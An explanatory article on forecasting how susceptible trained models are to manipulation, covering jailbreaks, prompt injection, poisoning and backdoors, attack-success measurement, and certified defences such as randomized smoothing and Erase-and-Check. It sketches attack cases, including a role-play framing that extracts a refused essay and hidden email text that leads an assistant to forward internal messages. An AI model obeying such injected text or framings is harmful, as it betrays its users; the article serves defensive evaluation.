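# Predicting How Susceptible a Trained Machine Learning Model Is to Manipulation Before an Attack

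## What is predicted, and how a prediction can be checked

A trained machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from weights, which are numerical settings that a training process has fitted to data. People can manipulate a model through its inputs, through its training data, or by changing its weights directly. Developers and the organisations that deploy their models want to know before an attack how easily a particular model could be manipulated. Researchers have tried to predict this by writing mathematical proofs, computing scores from the model, extrapolating from small trials to large ones, and comparing the model with others. Related work looks for signs that an attacker has already succeeded. Both kinds of work belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data.

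### The kinds of manipulation

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a stop sign that an image classifier misclassifies as a speed limit sign.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Suppose an AI homework tutor is trained not to write pupils' essays. A pupil asks it for a scene in which a character reads an essay aloud, and the tutor writes the whole essay.

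In prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them. A recipe page might contain white text telling any program that summarises it to add a verse about ducks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a more harmful version, in which an email contains hidden text asking for the last month of internal messages. The user wants only a summary of the inbox, but the assistant also forwards the messages.

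Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker adds or changes training data to alter the resulting model's behaviour. Spam filters were an early target. If enough people mark a gardening club's newsletter as junk, a filter that learns from their markings will start to block it. Poisoning is also a common way to install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. A bird classifier with a backdoor might name every species correctly except when a photograph has a small yellow square in one corner, in which case it answers "penguin". Someone who controls the weights or the training code can install a backdoor without changing the data.

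There are three separate questions about manipulation: how easily someone could manipulate a model, whether someone has already altered it, and whether someone is manipulating it now. Only the first calls for a prediction. The first jailbreak anyone tries may work on a model that nobody has altered, while a model with a backdoor may refuse every jailbreak and pass every ordinary test. Searching a trained model for a backdoor is a way to find out whether someone altered it in the past. To learn whether an assistant is currently following an injected instruction, an operator has to monitor the running system's inputs and behavior. The word "compromised" is used for both the altered model and the hijacked system.

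### Susceptibility depends on the attacker

Susceptibility is the probability that a specified kind of attacker, with a specified budget, succeeds in manipulating the model. A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. Without one, the probability has no definite value.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines susceptibility to jailbreaks in terms of a threat model. The threat model has three parts, which are a criterion for which responses count as a success, a distribution of harmful requests from which the attacker's goals are drawn, and the conditions of the attack (its constraints, resources and information). Susceptibility, α, is the chance that an attack under those conditions, on a request drawn from that distribution, produces a response that meets the criterion. If any of the three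 parts changes, α becomes a different quantity, even for the same model.

One important condition is the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with black-box access can only query the model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the attacker inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and use them to compute which change to an input would do the most damage. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case. Many cases fall in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

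A model's measured susceptibility can vary greatly with the attacker. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports how two black-box attackers performed against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the same 7,826 harmful requests. One attacker put every request through six fixed templates, such as encodings and role-play framings, and succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts (0.04%). The other, a language model, read Fable 5's replies, rewrote its prompts and pursued whichever approaches looked promising. It succeeded on 393 of the 7,826 requests (5.02%).

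Those percentages somewhat overstate the gap, because each attempt by the searching attacker is a whole search and each template attempt is not. But the templates broke at most about 0.2% of the requests, assuming each of their 17 successes was on a different request. The search broke at least 23 times as many, so neither figure alone can be taken as Fable 5's susceptibility.

The choice of attack also affects how models compare. In Franco's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.1 had nearly equal rates against the same searching attack, at 8.52% and 8.75%. Against a single persuasive rewording of each request, with no search, the rates were 3.00% and 7.63%. Some of that difference may come from the attacker, since Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1.

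A model's susceptibility also depends on the environment it works in. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported from Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that all 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. On a graphical interface, where the model operates a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards.

### Attack success rates and judges

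Susceptibility is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targets on which an attack succeeds. A target may be a harmful request, an image or a scenario with an injected instruction. ASR@N is the share of targets on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Conventions vary. Franco's template figure, for example, is based on attempts rather than requests.

The number of answers drawn per request can decide which attack looks better. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on the open model Llama 2 13B Chat, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. For the higher score, the experimenters had drawn 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one. For the lower score, they had drawn one answer per request. In their own test on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, Chouldechova and colleagues put undisguised harmful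 requests to the model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, so repeated attempts may explain most of the success credited to clever methods. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges.

A judge is the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines it as a function that takes the model's response and the original harmful request and returns true or false. The disguised prompt is not an input, because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted.

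Judges disagree, sometimes widely, about whether an attack succeeded. Franco had five language models, each from a different company, judge the same 6,840 attempts, all of which an automatic scorer had already flagged as successes. The share they called harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. Franco counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five models agreed. That rule is sensible, but a different one would have changed the rates throughout.

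The effect of a faulty judge follows from simple arithmetic. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

ASR = (share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example with two systems. Attacks succeed half the time on both, and the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded is right in 80% of cases on both. If the judge recognises 90% of the real successes on the first system and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate is 60%. If those shares are 76% and 16% on the second system, the measured rate is 46%. The second system then looks clearly safer, but the whole difference comes from the judge's errors.

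The requests used in a test can mislead in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts on political activities in a widely used set of supposedly forbidden prompts, and found only one where a helpful answer would clearly have broken the relevant company policy. A high attack success rate on prompts like these is little evidence that a model is easy to manipulate.

Even a well-measured ASR does not fully describe an attack. Xu and colleagues point out that an attack with a high rate may not work consistently when repeated, and that two attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses, which would call for different defences.

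### What failed attacks leave open

Predictions of susceptibility have to be checked against the results of the attacks that somebody thought to run, because nobody observes a model's true susceptibility. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, provided the judge was right to count it as a success, but a failed attack doesn't show that other attacks would fail too.

Failures put an upper limit on the plausible success rate of the attack that failed. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 independent trials without a success, for example, the success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that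 Anthropic's browser agent with Claude Opus 5 withstood attack in all of 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%.

This calculation depends heavily on the trials being independent. Three hundred rewordings of one idea may be closer to one trial than to 300. The limit also applies only to attacks of the kind the testers sampled, which I think is the more serious restriction in practice.

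The template attacks on Fable 5, for example, succeeded 17 times in 46,956 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for those templates is between roughly 0.02% and 0.06%. The searching attacker's rate of 5.02% is far outside that range. More template attempts would have narrowed the range but not brought it closer to 5%.

The only way to rule out attacks is with a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a model's output on a given input. Without a certificate, or for attacks outside its limits, a prediction has to be checked against another estimate.

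That estimate can also be too high for the attackers a model will actually face. Anthropic calls the threat model in some of its prompt injection tests "deliberately permissive", since the attacker refines its attacks directly on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually cannot see the deployment they are targeting, and each attempt raises their risk of detection.

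### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again, so a small chance of success per attempt may still mean a large chance of eventual success. If each attempt on a target succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 1%, 100 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

This calculation assumes that all targets are equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding against half of the targets and no chance against the rest. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attack will have succeeded against only 43% of the targets, and more attempts can never raise that share above 50%.

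| Attempts on each target | ASR@N if every target has a 1% chance | ASR@N if half have a 2% chance and half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The two cases are almost impossible to tell apart after ten attempts, so the first ten attempts are a poor basis for forecasting the result of the thousandth. A forecaster needs to know how the chance of success varies across targets, as well as its average. For a language model, a prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to that prompt shows the behaviour of concern.

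Some real targets seem to be easier to manipulate than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong prompt injections against that model of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% at ten attempts and 99% at 100. Either some targets hardly ever gave way, or the later attempts were too similar to the earlier ones to be independent, but the three percentages alone are not enough to tell which.

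Chouldechova and colleagues made the answers of Llama 2 models more random. The average success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small chance.

### What makes a prediction good

In a good prediction, the forecaster fixes the threat model, the judge, the number of attempts and the expected success rate before seeing the results of the attacks being predicted. There are so many choices that someone who makes them afterwards can nearly always find a version that fits the results.

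The test then has to use attacks that played no part in making the prediction. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", since a model may resist those and fail against a new one. Attacks also reflect the models on which people developed them. The benchmark Anthropic uses takes its attacks from public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. Models that were targets in those competitions tend to do worse on it, so Anthropic leaves them out of its comparison. A forecasting method developed and tested only on familiar attacks may capture their peculiarities and little about the model. The hardest test is an adaptive attack, which its author designs or adjusts with knowledge of the model and its defences.

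Predictions should also be calibrated. If a method gives a group of targets a 10% chance of being manipulated, attacks should succeed against about 10% of them. Checking this requires more than one forecast. A well-calibrated method could still be useless for choosing between models if it gave every model the average rate for all models.

Finally, a check should count underestimates and overestimates separately, because they can cancel out in an average. A method that predicts 5% for two models with measured rates of 1% and 9% has an average error of zero despite missing badly on both. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Someone who compounded Opus 4.5's 4.7% rate over 100 attempts would have expected attacks to succeed against 99% of targets, when the measured figure was 63%, and might have delayed a release or paid for unnecessary safeguards. Using the template results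 for Fable 5 to forecast the searching attacker's success would have given an estimate more than 100 times too low, and a developer who relied on it might have released the model with no further protection.

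## Proofs that limit what an attacker can achieve

A certificate is the only prediction of susceptibility that a cleverer attacker or more attempts cannot overturn. It is a proof, so it holds for every permitted change to the input, even if the attacker knows all the model's weights.

Most certificates concern image classifiers and define the permitted changes by distance. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, written ℓ2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 allows a single value to change from one extreme to the other. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the same distance allows 1,000 values to change by 8 steps each on the 0-to-255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

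### Score gaps and slopes

A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest. Suppose a photograph scores 7 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and less for every other class. The gap between the top two scores, called the logit margin, is 2. If cat's lead over any other class can shrink by at most 4 per unit of change to the photograph, an attacker has to change the photograph by at least 2/4 = 0.5 units to alter the decision. This is called a Lipschitz bound because a function's Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which its output can change.

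Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first guarantees of this kind for individual inputs. For each rival class, they divide the chosen class's lead over it by the steepest slope that lead can have within some distance r of the input. The certified radius is the smallest of these results, or r if that is smaller, because the bound on the slope holds only within r.

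"Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation" bounds the slope of the classifier's scores near the input, because a bound that holds everywhere is too pessimistic. A good classifier's scores are nearly flat across large regions and steep where one class gives way to another, and a global bound has to allow for the steepest place. In the paper's experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. However, the paper derives the local bound only for networks with a single hidden layer, and the computation grows rapidly with more layers. Measuring the slope at sampled points, as the CLEVER score does, is easier but gives an estimate instead of a proof.

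A deep network's Lipschitz constant can be bounded with less computation by multiplying the constants of its layers. If each of 20 layers could at most double a change, the product is about a million, although probably no real change grows nearly that much. The resulting certificate is valid but too weak to be useful. Researchers have therefore built networks in which no layer can amplify a change, so the constant of the whole network is at most 1. The certified ℓ2 radius is then the logit margin divided by √2, because the two scores can both move to close the gap. Computing this radius takes one run of the network.

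*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Lipschitz-constrained networks, compares one with an ordinary network on the same small photograph. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24. A large margin is not evidence of robustness unless something is known about how quickly it can shrink as the input changes.

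### Certifying with random noise

Randomized smoothing does not depend on a network's internal structure, so it works for networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues proved the guarantee for the version now in general use. It makes many copies of an image and adds independent random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. The network classifies each noisy copy, and the most common class is the answer. This whole procedure is called the smoothed classifier.

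Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top class, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other class. The smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28. The radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

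The formula works because moving the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the network's answers on the old cloud limit how different its answers on the new one can be. The worst case is a network whose errors all lie on the side towards which the attacker moves the image. In the example above, a move of 0.3 could then reduce the top class's share from 90% to about 75%, and a move of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, which is no longer a majority. Cohen and colleagues proved that the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about the network than these probabilities.

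Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so they estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. The reasoning resembles the rule of three for failed attacks, but these trials are independent because the defender draws the noise. The number of copies limits the certified radius, which is only about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 get the same label.

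The method requires a lot of computation. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large standard collection, took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Adding more noise allows larger certified radii but makes the pictures harder to classify. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that certifies its model this way and then deploys the original network without the noise has no guarantee.

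The protection also has a gap, because in practice the smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker who cannot change the majority may still be able to push the vote near a tie and force an abstention, which could be enough for someone trying to jam an automatic gate.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation required. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the input, and reports that this is nearly ten times faster. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it reports certifying 76.1% of images at a distance of 3, measured by adding up the absolute changes to all pixel values. An earlier method using the same type of noise certified 7.1%. But real networks are only approximately linear, even locally, so a figure that depends on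 this approximation is weaker than one derived from the sampling bound alone.

### Checking a network exactly or approximately

Verification takes an existing network, an input and a distance, and tries to prove that no change to the input within that distance alters the network's decision. In many networks each unit, called a ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input (it is "off") and passes a positive one through unchanged (it is "on"). If we know which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse. An exact verifier such as *Reluplex* (2017) in effect has to rule out an attack under every combination of on and off units that the permitted changes could produce. If those changes could leave n units either on or off, there may be 2ⁿ combinations, so 30 such undecided units could mean a billion. Good verifiers skip most of the combinations, but the problem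 is NP-complete, and every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. A relaxed verifier replaces each undecided unit with a simpler region that contains everything the unit could do. This is much faster, and any proof it finds is still valid, but the region also contains behaviour that the unit can't produce. The verifier may therefore find attacks that would fail on the real network, and it then returns no answer. The leading tools combine the two approaches by relaxing the whole problem and then splitting it into cases wherever the relaxation is too loose.

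The yearly verification competition gives an idea of the size of network that verification can handle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,618 test problems. Some still use the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Reluplex was tested on, which have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, appears in only 18 problems. The test set also includes two vision transformers, image models with the same general design as modern language models. Their creators deliberately shrank them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the task is to verify them against changes of a single brightness level.

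A proof about a network can also fail when implemented in software. The theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules because the earlier tolerances allowed one tool to prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. Brau and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which researchers formally checked the code of a published certifier and found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified a model on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, but attacks found adversarial examples within the supposedly safe distance.

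### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within a stated distance can alter the classification. It is a lower limit on the model's accuracy against the strongest attack allowed. Accuracy measured under an actual attack is an upper limit, since a better attack might have caused more errors. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) both report the two figures side by side for this reason. When the figures are close, they leave little uncertainty about how susceptible the model is to that threat.

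LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has the best recent certified accuracies among methods that need no random sampling. Its networks have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and scale up to two billion parameters. The table compares these accuracies with those of the smoothed ImageNet classifier from 2019.

| Images | Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
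| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 81.7% | 36/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same network | 92.7% | 55.8% | 108/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 63.6% | 55.2% | 36/255 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | 41.2% | 36/255 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion, trained for larger distances | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |
| ImageNet | smoothed network of 2019 | 57% | 37% | 1 |

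These figures are predictions of susceptibility in the strict sense. On CIFAR-10, the network classifies 92.7% of test images correctly, but 11 percentage points of that total lack a certificate at 36/255. An attacker restricted to that distance can therefore succeed on at most about 12% of the test images that the network gets right, however many attempts they make.

Smoothing still does better at the larger distance on ImageNet after seven years. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the smoothed classifier needs 100,000 runs per certificate and leaves a 0.1% chance of error, whereas LipNeXt needs one run. Hu and colleagues narrowed the gap by raising certified accuracy at that distance by 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks.

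The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 74% of images correctly under attack, according to Brau and colleagues. Its developers trained it on 300 million generated images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists it first on the public ranking RobustBench. LipNeXt's 81.7% is higher but applies to a quite different set of permitted changes. On RobustBench, the attacker can change every pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing them all by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 distance of 8 × √3,072 ≈ 443 levels, about twelve times LipNeXt's 36. If every value changes by the same amount, LipNeXt's certificate covers at most about two thirds of a level per value.

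Results on ImageNet are similar. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports accuracies under attack between 26% and 64% for models trained to resist attacks, when the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4 levels. Proofs currently cover much smaller changes than the best models seem to withstand. Better attacks and better proofs may both narrow this gap.

### Certificates against poisoned training data

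A certificate can also limit what an attacker achieves by tampering with the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the data into many separate parts, trains one classifier on each part, and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed formula assigns each training example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding one example doesn't move the others. Inserting or deleting one example therefore affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

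Suppose 100 classifiers vote on a photograph, with 60 for "cat", 30 for "dog" and 10 for other animals. Each poisoned example can change at most one vote from cat to dog, which narrows cat's lead of 30 by two. After 14 insertions cat still wins by 46 to 44, and after 15 the two are tied at 45. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of whichever class comes first in a fixed list, so the certificate covers 15 insertions if cat comes before dog and 14 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, possibly in two different parts, so each alteration uses up two of the 14 or 15.

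With this method, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST (handwritten digits), but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Each classifier learns from a small fraction of the data, which is enough to recognise a digit but not to tell cats from dogs reliably, so the classifiers disagree more often on CIFAR-10. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this weakness is mostly unavoidable. If its conjecture is right, the number of poisoned examples that any method can tolerate depends on how much clean data the task requires, and partition and vote comes within a constant factor of the best possible.

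The certificates are larger when an attacker can change only the labels. The images themselves can still be trusted, so every classifier can learn from all of them and needs only the labels from its own part of the training data. In this setting, half of the CIFAR-10 test images had certificates against more than 300 changed labels.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this holds only if the trigger does not work on a model trained with clean data. If a yellow square in the corner of a photograph confuses a bird classifier trained on clean data, limiting the poison does not help. The certificate holds even if nobody finds the poison, which is useful because some backdoors provably escape detection. But it applies only to a model trained this way from the start. For a model already trained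 another way, the prediction has to come from experiments with poisoned data.

### Text and language models

Little of this carries over directly to language models. Their central component, attention, multiplies parts of the input by one another, so there is no limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes (it has no Lipschitz constant). Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for older image networks. Exact verification of language models is even further from being practical, since the sentence classifier in the 2026 verification competition has about 4,000 parameters and even a modest language model has billions.

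A chatbot's output is also harder to certify than an image classifier's single decision, because many replies to the same question may be acceptable, and a harmless change in the question's wording may properly lead to a different reply. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current guarantees largely do not cover text generation or instruction following. Existing text certificates therefore protect a simpler decision, such as whether to flag a prompt as harmful.

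Proofs for text models usually measure change by the number of characters or words inserted, deleted or replaced. Brau and colleagues describe a text classifier whose developers bounded its Lipschitz constant, which limits how much its output can change per edit. A single run can therefore certify how many edits the classifier can withstand without changing its prediction. Smoothing can also be applied to text. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletions instead of the noise used for images, and *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models.

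Two certificates are specific to jailbreaks, and both address attacks that append a string of characters to a harmful request. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) set out the guarantees and their conditions in *Breaking the Assumptions*.

Erase-and-Check removes words from the end of a prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt. When an attacker adds no more text to the end than the method removes, one version is exactly the original harmful request, so the system catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches plain harmful requests. One filter caught 92% of those requests and another caught 99%.

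The number of checks needed depends on where the added text might be. Allowing for up to 20 added tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end of a prompt takes 21 checks. If the added block could be anywhere in a 200-token prompt, it takes about 3,800. If an attacker could scatter just three tokens through the prompt, it takes more than 1.3 million. Each additional check also adds a chance of rejecting a harmless prompt by mistake.

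SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the replies amount to a jailbreak. If random changes disable the attack in any one copy with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that they disable it in at least half of N copies is

Σ (N choose t) × qᵗ × (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

For ten copies, this comes to 99.4% when q = 0.8 but 15% when q = 0.3. The second figure is below the 30% for a single copy because voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. The defence also multiplies the computation required by the number of copies and makes ordinary answers somewhat worse.

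The guarantee depends on q, which depends on the attack. The theorem in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that changing some limited number of characters in the added string makes the jailbreak fail. An image certificate relies on the distance between the original and altered images, which anyone can measure, but a defender can learn whether a jailbreak is this fragile only by seeing it.

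None of these certificates covers a rewording that keeps the meaning. The pupil who asks the homework tutor for a scene in which a character reads an essay aloud has added no removable string to "write my essay". Deleting the end of the request does not reveal a plainer one, and a few misspellings don't change what it asks for. The two requests would produce the same essay, but they are many edits apart. Counting edits also fails when a small edit changes the meaning. "Do not feed the ducks" and "Do feed the ducks" differ by one word, and a classifier certified to treat them alike would always get one of them wrong.

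Pratap and colleagues tested how much this matters by auditing six defences that work on a model's input, including the two above. They used six openly available language models and 100 publicly circulating jailbreak prompts written in fluent language. Before looking at the results, they recorded how each defence should fail if its assumption did not hold. The prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time on average without any defence, and between 10.7% and 16.0% on average with each of the five defences meant for single prompts. The success rate rose in 11 of the 30 pairings of a model with one of these five defences. The sixth defence, which monitors whole conversations, missed most of the successful attacks that were spread over several turns.

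The averages depend heavily on two of the models, because the other four refused every prompt when undefended. An automatic judge labelled the replies, and people checked only some of the labels. Still, the pattern fits the predictions that Pratap and colleagues had written down, and it appeared without an adaptive attacker, since none of the prompts was written to defeat a particular defence. The theorems behind the certified defences remain true, but their conditions did not hold for these prompts.

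### Attacks outside the certificate and inputs without one

The same limit applies to images. A certificate for small changes in pixel values does not cover an attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign, photographs it from an odd angle or waits for dusk. Researchers measure changes by distance largely because it makes the proofs possible, but attackers can make changes that are large by that measure. A forecast based on a certificate therefore needs separate evidence about which changes attackers are likely to make. A certified answer may also be wrong. If a model confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake on every picture within the certified distance.

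The absence of a certificate is poor evidence that an input is easy to attack. A relaxed verifier may fail because its approximation was too loose, an exact one because it ran out of time, and a smoothed classifier because it drew too few noisy copies. The verifier in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* certified more than three times as many images as two leading tools had on the same two networks, which were trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. Most of the images it certified had therefore looked unprotected only because the earlier tools could not find a proof.

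## Scores computed from a model without attacking it

Most large networks have no useful certificate, so researchers have looked for scores they can compute from a model to indicate how easily someone could attack it. These scores may use the model's outputs, its gradients (how fast its outputs change as the input changes) or its internal activity. Many take far less computation than a proof or a full set of attacks. However, the scores guarantee nothing, and researchers have to run attacks at least once to find out whether a score works.

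A score can be used to rank one model's inputs by how easy they are to attack, or to rank several models by how susceptible they are. Success at one is little evidence of success at the other. Suppose someone multiplied all of a classifier's class scores by ten. Every logit margin would be ten times larger, but the classifier would make the same decisions and be just as susceptible. The inputs would also keep the same order, so the margins might still show which ones are easiest to attack. But comparing two classifiers by their average margins could be meaningless, because the difference might only reflect the scale of their scores.

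### Estimating the distance to a wrong answer

A Lipschitz bound requires the steepest slope of the chosen class's lead near the input, which is usually too hard to compute for a deep network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed estimating this slope from a sample and named the resulting score CLEVER.

CLEVER estimates the steepest slope near an input from the slopes at random points around it. The steepest slope in the sample is usually too low an estimate, because an ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 values and no sample can cover the space around it. CLEVER corrects for this with extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. If the slope has an upper limit, the largest slopes from many batches of points should approximately follow a reverse Weibull distribution,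 which ends at that limit.

Weng and colleagues draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points and keep the steepest slope from each batch. They fit the curve to these 500 slopes and use its end point as their estimate of the steepest slope overall. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 2, the steepest slope in any batch is 3.6 and the fitted curve ends at 4. Dividing the lead by the slope gives an estimated distance of 2/4 = 0.5, instead of the 0.56 that the sample alone would give. The photograph's score is the smallest such distance across all rival classes.

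CLEVER took 512,000 slope calculations for each rival class, whereas the strongest attack in the same study ran for 1,000 iterations on each ImageNet photograph. CLEVER is appealing because it doesn't depend on any particular attack and works on networks too large for exact verification.

The table compares CLEVER with that attack on three ImageNet classifiers, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. The attack gives an upper limit on the true distance, while CLEVER is meant to estimate a lower limit.

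| Classifier | Average ℓ2 distance at which the attack succeeded | Average CLEVER score | Images where CLEVER was higher than the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |

The average lower limit is below the average distance at which attacks succeeded, as it should be, but the two measures rank the classifiers in opposite orders. Either order could be wrong, since neither measure is exact. The last column shows a more serious problem. A lower limit is false if an attack succeeds at a smaller distance, and this happened for nearly a quarter of the images on Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues point out that in these cases the limit exceeded the attack distance by a fairly small amount.

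CLEVER scores each rival class separately, so it also indicates which mistakes are easiest to cause. On Inception-v3, the average estimated distance was 0.234 to the runner-up class and 0.524 to the least likely class. Averaging such scores over many photographs of each class would show which classes an attacker could most easily turn into which others.

### Hidden slopes

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes how gradient masking can make the CLEVER score fail completely. Gradient masking is anything that makes a network's gradients useless for finding attacks without removing the attacks. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. Its answers hardly change, and an attacker who alters the picture by several levels can still fool it. But its output is flat almost everywhere and jumps only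 where a pixel's rounded value changes. Every sampled slope is therefore zero, and the classifier gets the highest score the procedure allows.

CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp, which the theory allows. The true maximum slope is then enormous and the true guaranteed distance tiny, but CLEVER's random sample points almost never land on a ramp, so CLEVER overestimates the distance. A similar error can occur by accident when a computer rounds very small slopes to zero, and it can't be detected from the CLEVER score.

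Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that an evaluator can skip the rounding step when computing slopes, because the rounded picture is nearly the same as the original. They tested two kinds of masking on an ImageNet classifier, and neither inflated the score. The average score for a random wrong class was 0.356 without masking, 0.262 with fewer colour levels and 0.278 with JPEG compression. Weng and colleagues also said that CLEVER was intended for designers who know how their network processes its input.

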